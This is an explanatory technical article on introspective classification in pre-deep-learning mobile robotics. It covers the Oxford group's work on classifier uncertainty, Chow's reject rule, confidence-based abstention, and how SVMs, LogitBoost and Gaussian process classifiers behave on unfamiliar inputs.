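# Introspective classification in mobile robotics before deep learning

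## What does it mean for a classifier to know when it does not know?

A classifier is software that sorts what a robot's sensors pick up into categories such as "traffic light" or "background". Introspection, or introspective capacity, is a classifier's tendency to be uncertain when it is wrong and confident when it is right. Hugo Grimmett, Rohan Paul, Rudolph Triebel and Ingmar Posner, of the Mobile Robotics Group at the University of Oxford, introduced the term to robotics in 2013, at a conference in Karlsruhe. *Knowing When We Don't Know* argued that roboticists should judge classifiers by this quality as well as by the usual counts of right and wrong answers. The four published a longer journal article in 2016. In a later published correction, they kept the idea but withdrew the claim that the differences between their classifiers consistently improved a robot's decisions.

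The work grew out of V-Charge, an automated valet parking project. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's profile page *Hugo Grimmett*, Grimmett joined the group in 2011 as a doctoral student on the project, whose partners included Volkswagen, Bosch, ETH Zurich, TU Braunschweig and Parma University. They wanted electric cars to drive off, park and charge with no one inside. In such a car, a wrong label can cause a collision. *My car drives parks and charges itself for me*, a notice from the European Union's research information service, CORDIS, reports successful tests at Stuttgart airport in April 2014.

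### From image to action

Between about 2005 and 2015, robots typically classified what they saw in a fixed series of steps, as in the Oxford experiments on road signs and traffic lights. The software first cut a small window out of the camera image. It then compared the window with 200 stored image patches, each between 8×8 and 14×14 pixels, and recorded how well each patch matched. These 200 numbers were the window's features. People designed this procedure by hand, whereas a deep neural network learns its features from images.

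A classifier trained on a few hundred labelled examples then turned the 200 numbers into a score. A support vector machine (SVM), for instance, finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and its score is the input's signed distance from that boundary. An S-shaped curve converted the score into a probability, say 0.97 for "traffic light". The robot then chose to stop or go based on that probability and how bad each possible mistake would be.

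Roboticists mostly judged this chain by precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported traffic lights that really are traffic lights, and recall is the share of real traffic lights that the classifier reports. Both measures count only labels, so a traffic light labelled "background" counts as the same miss whether the classifier gave that label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

The popular methods had similar precision and recall. In the 2013 paper, Grimmett and colleagues compared two SVMs, two Gaussian process classifiers (which average their prediction over all functions consistent with the training data, weighted by probability) and LogitBoost (which adds up many weak learners). On 2,000 test windows from a drive through central Paris, precision ranged from 0.963 to 0.982 and recall from 0.909 to 0.931. On two kinds of German road sign, all five reached a precision of 1.000, with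 recall between 0.965 and 0.995.

### Measuring uncertainty

To compare what precision and recall leave out, the Oxford group needed a measure of how uncertain a single output is. They used normalised entropy. For an input *x* and *c* possible classes it is

$$H_N = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} p(y = C_i \mid x)\,\log_c p(y = C_i \mid x)$$

where each *p* is the probability that the classifier assigns to one class. Taking the logarithm to base *c* divides the ordinary entropy by its maximum, so the result runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (all classes equally likely). With two classes, and *z* as the probability of one of them, the formula becomes −*z* log₂ *z* − (1 − *z*) log₂(1 − *z*). A probability of 0.55 gives a normalised entropy of 0.99, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.47, and 0.99 gives 0.08. The curve is flat in the middle and steep at the ends, so fairly lopsided probabilities still count as quite uncertain.

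The group considered one alternative to entropy from the literature on active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. This alternative uses only the gap in probability between the two most probable classes. It behaves much like entropy when there are two classes, but ignores the rest of the distribution when there are more. Neither measure takes into account whether the label is correct, so someone has to compare the values with the true labels to assess introspection.

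### The definition, and how it moved

In 2013 the group defined introspective capacity in terms of the classifier's experience, meaning its training data. They wrote that its confidence should reflect "how qualified the system is to make a judgement on the current test datum". The classifier should therefore be more confident when an input resembles its training examples than when it resembles none of them.

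By 2016 the emphasis had moved from experience to mistakes. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, calls a classifier introspective if it gives appropriate probabilities, is confident when right, and "makes mistakes only with high uncertainty". *Confidence Boosting*, a 2013 workshop paper by Triebel, Grimmett and Posner, had given an intermediate definition, in which an introspective classifier is very often correct when certain and incorrect only when uncertain.

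The change was gradual, since the first paper already expressed a preference for classifiers that are uncertain when they err, and the journal article still treated distance from the training data as key. But the two wordings call for different tests. Testing whether confidence reflects experience requires knowing how an input relates to the training set, while testing whether mistakes come with high uncertainty requires labelled test inputs and enough errors to examine. The journal article acknowledges that a classifier with perfect results provides no evidence about how it handles errors, unless it is also tested on something entirely unfamiliar.

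### Why robots in particular

Most classifiers rely on the assumption that training and test data are independent and identically distributed, that is, drawn from the same source in the same proportions. A robot that works outdoors for months routinely violates this assumption. The same parked car looks different in rain, at dusk or from a new angle, and eventually the robot encounters a kind of object that was not in the training set. The Oxford group accepted that more training data would help, but expected long operation to produce more variety than any training set could cover. They had in mind errors that are rare in any test but certain to accumulate over a robot's working life.

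Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues observed in *Driven Learning for Driving* (2013) that roboticists had gone to great lengths to model uncertainty when answering "where am I?" but had not yet done so for "what is this?". A robot can drive closer, wait for another view, or ask a person, which a program sorting a photo archive usually cannot do. These options are useful only if the classifier's output shows when to use them.

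### A worked example

Suppose two classifiers each process 100 image windows, 50 with a traffic light and 50 without. Each misses five lights and raises five false alarms, so both have a precision and recall of 45 out of 50, or 0.90. Both give a probability of 0.99 to each of their 90 correct labels. They differ only on the ten errors, where classifier A gives its wrong labels a probability of 0.55 (a normalised entropy of 0.99) and classifier B gives its wrong labels 0.99 (an entropy of 0.08).

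A robot can also decline to classify a window and do something else, such as ask a person, which researchers call abstention. If the robot asks whenever normalised entropy exceeds 0.5, then with A it asks about ten windows, all of them errors, and acts on 90 correct labels. With B it never asks, and it acts on ten wrong labels, five of them missed traffic lights. A lower threshold would not help with B, because its errors and its correct answers have the same entropy, so any threshold that flagged the errors would flag every window.

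In their later corrigendum, Grimmett and colleagues constructed a similar pair of idealised classifiers, both wrong 25% of the time. One is equally likely to err whatever probability it gives. The other makes all its mistakes when its probability is near 0.5, and is always right when its uncertainty is below a certain level. Most of the real classifiers that the group tested fell somewhere between these two ideals.

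Precision and recall at one threshold cannot separate A from B, but a full precision–recall curve could. The curve shows both measures as the threshold varies, so it depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. If every probability moved closer to 0 or 1 while keeping the same order, the classifier would be much more confident, but its curve would not change.

### Three questions in one word

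"Introspection" can refer to at least three properties, and a classifier may have one without the others.

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.9 are right. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes the usual estimate, the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares stated confidence with accuracy in each. A third classifier, C, makes the same ten errors as A and B and gives every answer a probability of 0.90, so it is calibrated even though its probabilities do not distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

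| Classifier | Probability when right | Probability when wrong | Average calibration gap | Errors left after deferring 10 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.064 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.090 | 9 on average |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 9 on average |

C is perfectly calibrated over these 100 windows but useless for deciding which of them to hand over. A is badly calibrated at the low end, since its answers at 0.55 confidence are never right, but its confidence scores perfectly separate its errors from its correct answers.

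This sorting, which ranks errors as less certain than correct answers, is the property closest to the 2016 definition. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give it an exact form. Their selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a confidence score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. If the ordinary classifier is right 90% of the time, a perfect ranking yields no errors as long as the system answers at most 90% of inputs. Beyond that point, accuracy falls as 0.9 divided by the share answered. Classifier A matches this ideal, while B and C stay at 90% accuracy however many inputs they decline.

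Rabanser and Papernot also show why recalibrating the probabilities after training does little for abstention. The common methods rescale the probabilities but rarely change how the answers rank. Lowering all of B's probabilities from 0.99 to 0.90 turns it into C, which is calibrated but still gives its ten errors the same probability as its correct answers. In the Oxford results, higher entropy on errors may therefore come from a better ranking or merely from lower confidence in every answer.

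The last property is high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries will give a roadworks sign one of those two labels. Either is wrong, so the classifier should be highly uncertain. The 2013 definition suggests that it will be, but training for the original task doesn't guarantee this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that happens to have some feature separating cats from dogs. They trained a neural network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance from the training data scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from familiar images, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier can also be highly uncertain about a blurred picture of a familiar object,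 so high uncertainty doesn't always mean that an input is new.

Their networks differ greatly from the Oxford group's hand-designed features, but the same reasoning applies. The Oxford group also saw the difficulty, writing in 2016 that nobody can guarantee that an unseen class will lie far from the training data.

The evidence is mixed on how closely the three properties are related in practice. In the benchmark of *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), methods known to improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily improve the detection of errors on familiar ones. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) likewise found methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs poorly suited to finding errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), however, reports that across 25 clinical conditions, where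 calibration was worse on patients who had the condition, discarding the model's least confident predictions tended to improve performance less, or even reduce it. These findings are compatible, because poor calibration and poor ranking can share a cause, such as too few examples of the rarer class, and correcting one can still leave the other unchanged.

The Oxford papers never fully separated the three. The 2016 article describes a "perfectly introspective" classifier as one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, whose confidence correlates strongly with correctness, and whose classifications with an uncertainty of 0.9 are wrong one time in ten. The last is a calibration requirement, but it is oddly worded. It makes sense only if 0.9 is the probability of the label. If 0.9 is a normalised entropy, the favoured label has a probability of about 0.68, and a calibrated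 classifier would be wrong nearly one time in three.

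## How did robots deal with doubtful classifications before 2013?

Before 2013, several groups had built systems that asked for help or gathered more data when a classification was doubtful, and one group had measured how well different confidence scores identified a robot's errors. The idea that a classifier should sometimes withhold its answer was more than fifty years old by then. Grimmett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first work in robotics to characterise the introspective properties of commonly used classifiers.

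### Chow's rule

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the recognition of worn or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to each possible consequence, and the best system has the lowest expected loss. The machine may also reject a character, typically leaving it for a person to read. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

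Under the rule, the classifier finds the most probable class and rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold *T*. The threshold follows from the costs. Suppose, as Highleyman (1962) did, that a correct answer costs nothing, every error costs the same amount $c_e$, and every rejection costs a smaller amount $c_r$. If the most probable class has probability *p*, then answering costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average, because the answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Choosing any other class would only raise that cost. Rejecting costs $c_r$ whatever the input, so the machine should reject when

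$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e} = T$$

If a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a person, a robot should ask whenever the probability of its most likely class is below 0.9. If a mistake is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so asking is worthwhile only if it is less than half as bad as a mistake.

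For two classes, a threshold on normalised entropy is equivalent to Chow's rule, since entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1. A normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.89, which is the right threshold if a mistake is about nine times as bad as a question. When Grimmett and colleagues plotted how many answers each classifier would give at different entropy thresholds, they were in effect varying how much worse a mistake is than a question.

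A contest can build the same trade-off into its scoring. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *w* points and no answer scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* on average, which is positive when *p* > *w*/(1 + *w*). With a penalty of half a point, a contestant should answer whenever *p* exceeds one third. A penalty of nine points raises that threshold to 0.9. With only two classes, a contestant has no reason to abstain if the penalty is below one point, because the better guess is right at least half the time.

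A robot's mistakes are rarely all equally serious. Suppose a missed traffic light carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 10 and a question 1, and *q* is the probability of a light. The expected penalty is 100*q* for answering "background" and 10(1 − *q*) for answering "traffic light", so asking is best when *q* is between 0.01 and 0.9. The robot should therefore ask at *q* = 0.05, even though the classifier gives "background" a probability of 0.95. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule that a classifier should abstain when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

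This approach depends on the quality of the classifier's probabilities. Grimmett and colleagues warned that if a classifier is overconfident, even a very high penalty for mistakes often won't change the decision. Under the formula, a robot asks only if the penalty for a mistake is more than 1/(1 − *p*) times the penalty for asking. If the classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9999, that factor is 10,000.

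Chow had proved that the rule is optimal when the probabilities are known exactly. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that it need not be optimal when a classifier estimates them. In their example, two classes have overlapping bell-shaped distributions, and in the overlap the classifier overestimates the probability of the first class and underestimates that of the second. A single threshold *T* then accepts some inputs labelled as the first class that it should reject and rejects some labelled as the second that it should accept, and no value of *T* corrects both mistakes.

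Fumera and colleagues replaced Chow's single rejection threshold with a separate one for each class. They tested this on 5,820 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate with separate thresholds than with a single one at every rejection rate, and a neural network gave similar results. However, they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used for the comparison. A single threshold is the case in which all five are equal, so a good search over five could hardly do worse on those pixels. The gain on new images might have been smaller.

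Separate thresholds for each class can correct a bias that affects a whole class, but they don't help when two inputs receive the same label and probability but deserve different degrees of trust, for instance because only one resembles the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. An input may be ambiguous, lying close to the boundary between classes, or novel, lying far from the training data. Chow's rule deals only with ambiguity, because it compares the known classes and has no term for an input that belongs to none of them.

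### SVM margins as a measure of confidence

Pronobis and Caputo (2007), in *Confidence-based Cue Integration for Visual Place Recognition*, wanted a robot to "know what it knows" in roughly the sense the Oxford group later took up. Their robot had to recognise from a single image which of five indoor areas it was in, including a kitchen, a corridor and two offices. The images came from two robots, Minnie and Dumbo, with cameras 98 cm and 36 cm above the floor. People drove the robots through the rooms in cloudy weather, in sunshine and at night over more than two weeks, so furniture moved and people came and went.

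One version of the system trained an SVM for each room to separate that room from the other four. Each SVM computed a new image's signed distance from its boundary, and the system chose the room with the largest distance. Confidence was the gap between the two largest distances, so an image was doubtful when the top two rooms, such as the kitchen and the corridor, scored almost the same.

Pronobis and Caputo also proposed a modified measure that compares, for each room, the new image's distance from the boundary with the average distance of that room's training images. The classifier chooses the room with the smallest difference, and the confidence is the gap between that difference and the next smallest.

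Suppose, for example, that the only rooms are a kitchen and a corridor, and that typical images of each lie at a distance of 1 on their own side of the boundary. A typical kitchen image scores 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the corridor, and both the ordinary gap and the modified measure give it a confidence of 2. An odd image that scores 10 for the kitchen and −10 for the corridor gets a confidence of 20 from the ordinary gap, but 11 − 9 = 2 from the modified measure. The modified confidence does not grow with distance from the boundary, but it does not fall either, so the odd image gets the same confidence as a typical kitchen image.

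Pronobis and Caputo acknowledged that distance-based confidence depends on how well the model reflects the test data. They wrote that it works best when images are hard to classify because the SVM cannot perfectly separate the classes in training. In Ruggieri and Pugnana's terms, it suits ambiguous images better than novel ones.

They ran 12 experiments under similar lighting, 24 in which the lighting changed between training and test, and 24 in which they trained on one robot's images and tested on the other's. They also tested a third confidence measure, based on an SVM for each pair of rooms. For all three measures, accuracy on the images above the confidence threshold rose as more images fell below it, so errors were more common among the doubtful images. When the system could name more than one room for 30% of images, the share of images for which it named the right room rose by 5.2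 to 12 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the task.

The system then used its confidence to decide whether an image needed a second cue. The first cue was a histogram of filter responses over the whole image. If this left the confidence below a threshold, the system calculated the second cue, a description of small patches around distinctive points, which took much more computing. It then added the weighted scores from the two cues and chose a room again.

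The system needed the second cue on about 40% of images to match the accuracy of using both cues on every image. This saved about 55% of the computation on average. It achieved 70% of the gain in accuracy by using the second cue on only the most doubtful 7% of images under stable lighting, and the most doubtful 22% when the lighting varied.

This is the closest precedent for the Oxford comparison, since it tests several confidence measures on a robotics task by how accuracy changes as the system sets aside more images. But all three measures came from SVMs. Even when the system set no images aside, the modified measure was 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate at identifying rooms than the ordinary gap, and 1.5 to 5.7 points more accurate than the pairwise measure. Its better results on the confident images could therefore come partly from more accurate room labels.

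A gap between distances is also not a probability, so Chow's formula cannot convert the penalties for a mistake and for extra computing into a threshold, and researchers have to find one by experiment. Pronobis, Caputo and Martinez Mozos later fed the margin scores from each cue into another SVM, which learned how much weight to give each cue for each class (*SVM-based discriminative accumulation scheme for place recognition*).

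### Asking a teacher

A robot can also get more information from a person. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), Chernova and Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University studied agents that learn a task from a teacher's demonstrations. A classifier trained on these demonstrations chooses an action from a description of the agent's current situation. The aim is for the agent to need fewer demonstrations as it practises.

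Chernova and Veloso drew on earlier systems with a similar purpose. Clouse's "Ask for Help" framework (1996) had an agent request advice when it rated all its possible actions about equally. In Grollman and Jenkins's "Dogged Learning" (2007), a robot signalled how certain it was, and the teacher decided whether to give another demonstration.

Chernova and Veloso's agent decides for itself whether to act or ask for a demonstration, by applying two tests before each action. It measures the distance from its current situation to the nearest one in its training data, and it checks the classifier's confidence in the chosen action. It acts alone only if the distance is below one threshold and the confidence is above another. Otherwise it pauses and asks the teacher for a demonstration, adds the teacher's action to its training data, retrains the classifier and updates both thresholds. At the start,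 the distance threshold is zero and the confidence threshold is infinite, so the teacher controls everything. While the agent waits, it keeps observing, and it resumes by itself if the situation changes to one it can handle.

Chernova and Veloso used the distance test because a classifier can be confident even in an unfamiliar situation. In their example, training points form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers would be most confident in the middle, far from anything the teacher had demonstrated. Chernova and Veloso set the distance threshold at three times the average distance between a training point and its nearest neighbour.

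For the confidence test, they argued against a single fixed threshold because the same value can be too strict where two actions are easy to tell apart and too lenient where the training data overlap. Their algorithm therefore adjusts the threshold to the data and to each decision boundary. Fumera and colleagues had also replaced the single threshold with several, but theirs varied by class.

In a complex simulated driving task, agents that chose when to ask for demonstrations needed fewer of them than agents whose teacher chose. Chernova and Veloso attributed this to differences between what the teacher and the agent can perceive. But the agents sometimes made mistakes without asking, because a classifier that has seen little data in some region may generalise too far. The full method therefore let the teacher step in after a wrong action and show the right one. Chernova and Veloso found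 these corrections critical for the best performance, which means their two tests together missed some important errors.

The method also assumes that the agent can stop while it waits. Many robots can do this, but a car in moving traffic often cannot. For the car, the penalty for asking, Chow's $c_r$, would include the danger of stopping and so would change from one moment to the next.

### Looking for unfamiliar images

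Other researchers measured novelty without using classes. *Enabling Learning From Large Datasets* (Dima, Hebert and Stentz, 2004) dealt with outdoor vehicles that collected far more images than anyone could label. It used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every data point and adds the bumps, so the total is high where points are dense and low where they are sparse. Triebel and colleagues describe the result as a "surprise" score for image patches, with a person labelling only the least likely ones.

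Dima and colleagues tested the method on data from two vehicles. Labelling a few of the selected images gave classification performance comparable to labelling hundreds from the same dataset. To save labelling effort, the method chose images from a stored dataset without human help, and it tended to pick scenes that a person would also consider important. A moving robot could use a surprise score to detect unusual scenes, but not to judge whether the classifier's label was likely to be wrong.

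Triebel and colleagues also describe a method for place recognition by Paul and Newman (2011), which used a topic model. Such a model treats an image as a collection of visual "words" and explains it as a mixture of themes that often occur together. Perplexity measures how badly the model explains an image. For *n* words it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

If the model gives every word in an image a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, the same as for a choice among 50 equally likely words. The robot picked out the images with the highest perplexity and retrieved others with related themes to improve its model of the places where it worked. Like the surprise score, high perplexity indicates that the model lacks experience of an image. Rohan Paul later co-authored the 2013 paper on introspection.

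An approach from computer vision came closer to combining ambiguity and novelty. Kapoor, Grauman, Urtasun and Darrell (2010) used a Gaussian process classifier to choose which images of objects a person should label, then used the new labels to improve the classifier. The classifier gives each image an average score and a variance, which they used to select uncertain images. An average near zero means that the two classes are evenly matched, while a large variance means that the training data don't determine the score well.

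Triebel and colleagues called the work of Kapoor and colleagues the most closely related to their own. They added that Kapoor's group had used an inherently introspective classifier but had not chosen it for that reason. The group used it to learn from fewer labels and did not examine whether it was more uncertain about its mistakes than an SVM would be.

### What the 2013 comparison added

Grimmett and colleagues acknowledged that robots already acted on classifier output, for example to plan a path or to choose clarifying questions in a conversation with a person, but complained that these systems relied on the output without checking it. They also wrote that nobody in robotics had considered whether the classifiers in use were suitable in this respect. Their paper does not cite Pronobis and Caputo's 2007 article, Chernova and Veloso, Dima and colleagues, or Chow.

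Pronobis and Caputo compared confidence measures by their effect on accuracy, and Chernova and Veloso explained how a classifier can be most confident where it has no data. But none of these earlier studies compared how trustworthy the probabilities from several families of classifier were on the same task. Chernova and Veloso, for instance, designed their algorithm to work with any classifier that reports a confidence, and added the distance test to guard against misplaced confidence.

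The Oxford experiments kept much more constant. All five classifiers used the same 200 features and training examples. Grimmett and colleagues paired each SVM with a Gaussian process classifier that used the same kind of kernel, the function that measures how similar two inputs are. One pair used a linear kernel and the other a squared exponential kernel, in which similarity decreases as inputs get farther apart. The researchers deliberately did not choose kernels to suit the task. Because the classifiers had such similar precision and recall, a large difference in their uncertainty would be hard to attribute to one method being better at finding traffic lights.

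The classifiers' accuracies were close but not equal. The test set contained 1,000 windows with a traffic light and 1,000 without, and the published precision and recall imply about 86 and 91 errors for the two SVMs, 108 for LogitBoost, and 113 and 116 for the two Gaussian process classifiers. A well-calibrated classifier that makes more mistakes should be less certain on average, so some of the Gaussian process classifiers' extra uncertainty could reflect their slightly lower accuracy.

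## Why do some classifiers stay confident on unfamiliar inputs?

Grimmett and colleagues explained why some classifiers are less confident than others on unfamiliar inputs by a single factor, the number of possible decision boundaries each one takes into account. A few hundred training examples rarely determine one boundary, so many different lines could separate, for example, stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. These lines classify inputs close to the training examples the same way, but they spread apart farther away. A classifier that keeps only one line puts a distant input firmly on one side of it, while one that averages over all the plausible lines gives a probability closer to 0.5 because the input falls on different sides of different lines.

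In symbols, the training data *X* and labels *Y* make each model *m* in some family more or less probable. An averaging classifier predicts the label *y* of a new input *x* with

$$p(y \mid x, X, Y) = \int p(y \mid m, x)\; p(m \mid X, Y)\; dm$$

Suppose only three boundaries are plausible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under these boundaries, the probability that a new sign is a stop sign is 0.99, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. The weighted average is 0.695, but a classifier that uses only the most probable boundary outputs 0.99.

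The Oxford group classed support vector machines (SVMs) and LogitBoost as single-boundary methods and Gaussian process classifiers as averaging methods. They illustrated the distinction with a diagram, but neither the 2013 paper nor the 2016 article derives from the formulas how each classifier behaves far from the training data. That behavior is easy to work out, and it does not match the two categories neatly.

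### Support vector machines

An SVM gives a new input *x* the score

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x) + w_0$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of example $x_i$, and *k* is the kernel, which measures similarity. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $w_0$, called the bias. Most weights are zero, and the examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

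The score is not a probability. Platt (1999) noted that one could train a kernel classifier to produce probabilities directly, but that the resulting model would lose the SVM's sparseness, its reliance on only some of the training examples. He therefore trained an ordinary SVM and then fitted a sigmoid to its scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(A f(x) + B)}$$

The Oxford group fitted *A* and *B* on examples they had not used to train the SVM. Their software followed Lin, Lin and Weng's *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, which replaced Platt's fitting procedure with one that converges in theory and avoids numerical difficulties.

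The sigmoid receives only the score, so two inputs with the same score get the same probability, even if one lies among the training examples and the other is far from all of them.

With a linear kernel, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Its size is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary, with opposite signs on the two sides, so the probability tends to 1 far away on one side and 0 on the other. With *A* = −2 and *B* = 0, a score of 1 gives a probability of 0.88, a score of 3 gives 0.9975 and a score of 6 gives 0.999994. Moving an input parallel to the boundary doesn't change its score. A linear SVM therefore gives an uncertain prediction for an unfamiliar sign only if the sign falls near the boundary.

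The squared exponential kernel, which SVM users usually call the radial basis function, behaves differently. For two inputs a distance *d* apart it is

$$k = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. The kernel is 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Far from all the training data every term in the sum vanishes and only the bias remains. The probability then tends to $1/(1+\exp(A w_0 + B))$, which is the same in every direction and need not be 0.5.

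A bias can arise because one class's training examples are more scattered than the other's. Suppose that class + has five training examples, all far apart, and class − has a tight cluster of almost identical examples far from those five. The widest-margin solution gives every + example a score of 1 and every − example a score of −1. An SVM's weights must add up to the same total for both classes. Each + example therefore contributes 1/3 at its own location, the cluster contributes −5/3 at its location, and the bias is 2/3. If *A* = −4 and *B* = 0, an input far from all the training examples gets a 0.935 probability of belonging to class +. If both classes were equally scattered, the bias would be 0 and the probability 0.5.

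In the 2013 Oxford measurements, the SVM with this kernel gave most unfamiliar road signs a normalised entropy of around 0.3, with little spread. This is consistent with their scores having settled near a constant. Grimmett and colleagues attributed the narrow spread to probabilities that change only gradually far from the boundary.

Whether a constant probability on unfamiliar inputs is harmful depends on the task. A traffic light detector that labels every unfamiliar object "background" with a probability of 0.95 will be right about a litter bin but wrong about a kind of traffic light missing from its training set.

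### LogitBoost

LogitBoost's weak learners are usually small decision trees. It trains them one after another and gives more weight each time to examples that the earlier trees handled badly. In 2016 the Oxford group used 500 learners. The method turns their weighted sum *f* into a probability with

$$p = \frac{\exp(f)}{\exp(f) + \exp(-f)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2f)}$$

As Grimmett and colleagues pointed out, this is Platt's sigmoid with *A* fixed at −2 and *B* at 0. LogitBoost has no separate step that adjusts the curve to held-out examples. A sum of 1 gives a probability of 0.88 and a sum of 3 gives 0.9975. With 500 trees, the sum reaches 3 if each tree contributes only 0.006 on average.

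A decision tree compares features with thresholds. If the highest threshold for some feature is 0.8, the tree treats values of 0.81 and 0.95 identically. Once an input has moved past the last threshold in some direction, LogitBoost's sum of tree outputs stops changing, and so does the probability. The probability can settle at different constants in different directions, whereas an SVM with a squared exponential kernel approaches the same constant in every direction. Nothing in the LogitBoost formula makes these constants close to 0.5, although an object that resembles a stop sign in some features and a lorry sign in others may get a small sum, and so a probability near 0.5, because the contributions cancel.

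The Oxford group expected LogitBoost to share the SVM's problems because it also settles on a single boundary. Its training objective, which is to maximise the probability it assigns to the training labels, may be another cause. Once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, scaling up all the sums always raises that probability. The group chose the learning rate and tree depth by cross-validation, which tests candidate settings on held-out parts of the training data. But this does little to limit the sums if the held-out examples are also on the correct side, as they usually would be for two easily separated road signs.

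### Gaussian process classifiers

A Gaussian process classifier assumes that a hidden function *f* gives each input a score, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. The prior, which is the distribution over possible functions before training, is a Gaussian process, meaning that the values of *f* at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. In *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, Williams and Barber (1998) combined this prior with the training data and averaged over the remaining uncertainty in *f* instead of choosing a single function.

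Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) point out in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* that the prior normally has a mean of zero everywhere, which gives each class a probability of one half before training. Each training label then makes functions with the wrong sign at that example less probable. The updated distribution is called the posterior.

For a new input, the classifier works out the distribution of the hidden function's value there and averages the sigmoid over it. Suppose that this distribution is normal, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². If the sigmoid is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the average has an exact formula:

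$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Φ(*f*) is the probability that *f* plus standard normal noise is positive. When *f* is uncertain, the sum has mean *μ* and variance 1 + *σ*², and the formula gives the probability that it is positive.

Suppose a probit classifier's estimate of the underlying function has a mean of 2 at some input. With no uncertainty about the function, the class probability is 0.977. A variance of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.97, but a variance of 9 lowers it to 0.74. A robot that asks for help when the probability is below 0.9 would act when the variance is 0.1 and ask for help when it is 9.

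Averaging does not change which label is more probable. Dividing the mean by a positive number cannot change its sign, so *p* exceeds 0.5 exactly when the mean is positive. Kuss and Rasmussen note that the error rate depends only on the sign of the mean. Precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5 therefore cannot show whether a classifier averages.

Averaging can also change how a classifier ranks its answers by confidence. Suppose one input has mean 2 and variance 9, and another has mean 1 and variance 0.1. Without averaging, their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.84, so the first looks safer. With averaging, they are 0.74 and 0.83, so the second does. Recalibration rarely changes the ranking because it uses only the score, while averaging also uses each input's variance. If the variance is high where mistakes are common, averaging can improve the choice of which inputs to hand to a person.

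### The same classifier with two kernels

With a squared exponential kernel, an input's similarity to every training example tends to zero as it moves away from them. The mean and variance of the hidden function return to their prior values, which for the mean is zero. The probability therefore approaches Φ(0), or 0.5, in every direction.

Even without averaging, a classifier that used only the mean function and no variance would end at Φ(0) = 0.5. Averaging only brings it there sooner. The table shows this for the training set of five scattered examples and a tight cluster, as an input moves away from one of the scattered + examples and from all the other data. It assumes a prior variance of 9 for the Gaussian process and the same sigmoid as before for the SVM.

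| Distance in length scales | SVM with Platt scaling | Gaussian process, mean function only | Gaussian process, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Very far | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a distance of one length scale from the training data, averaging accounts for most of the gap between the SVM and the Gaussian process classifier. At three length scales, almost all of the gap arises because the Gaussian process returns to a prior mean of zero, while the SVM returns to a bias left over from fitting the boundary. Both versions of the Gaussian process would have the same fault as the SVM if their prior mean were far from zero.

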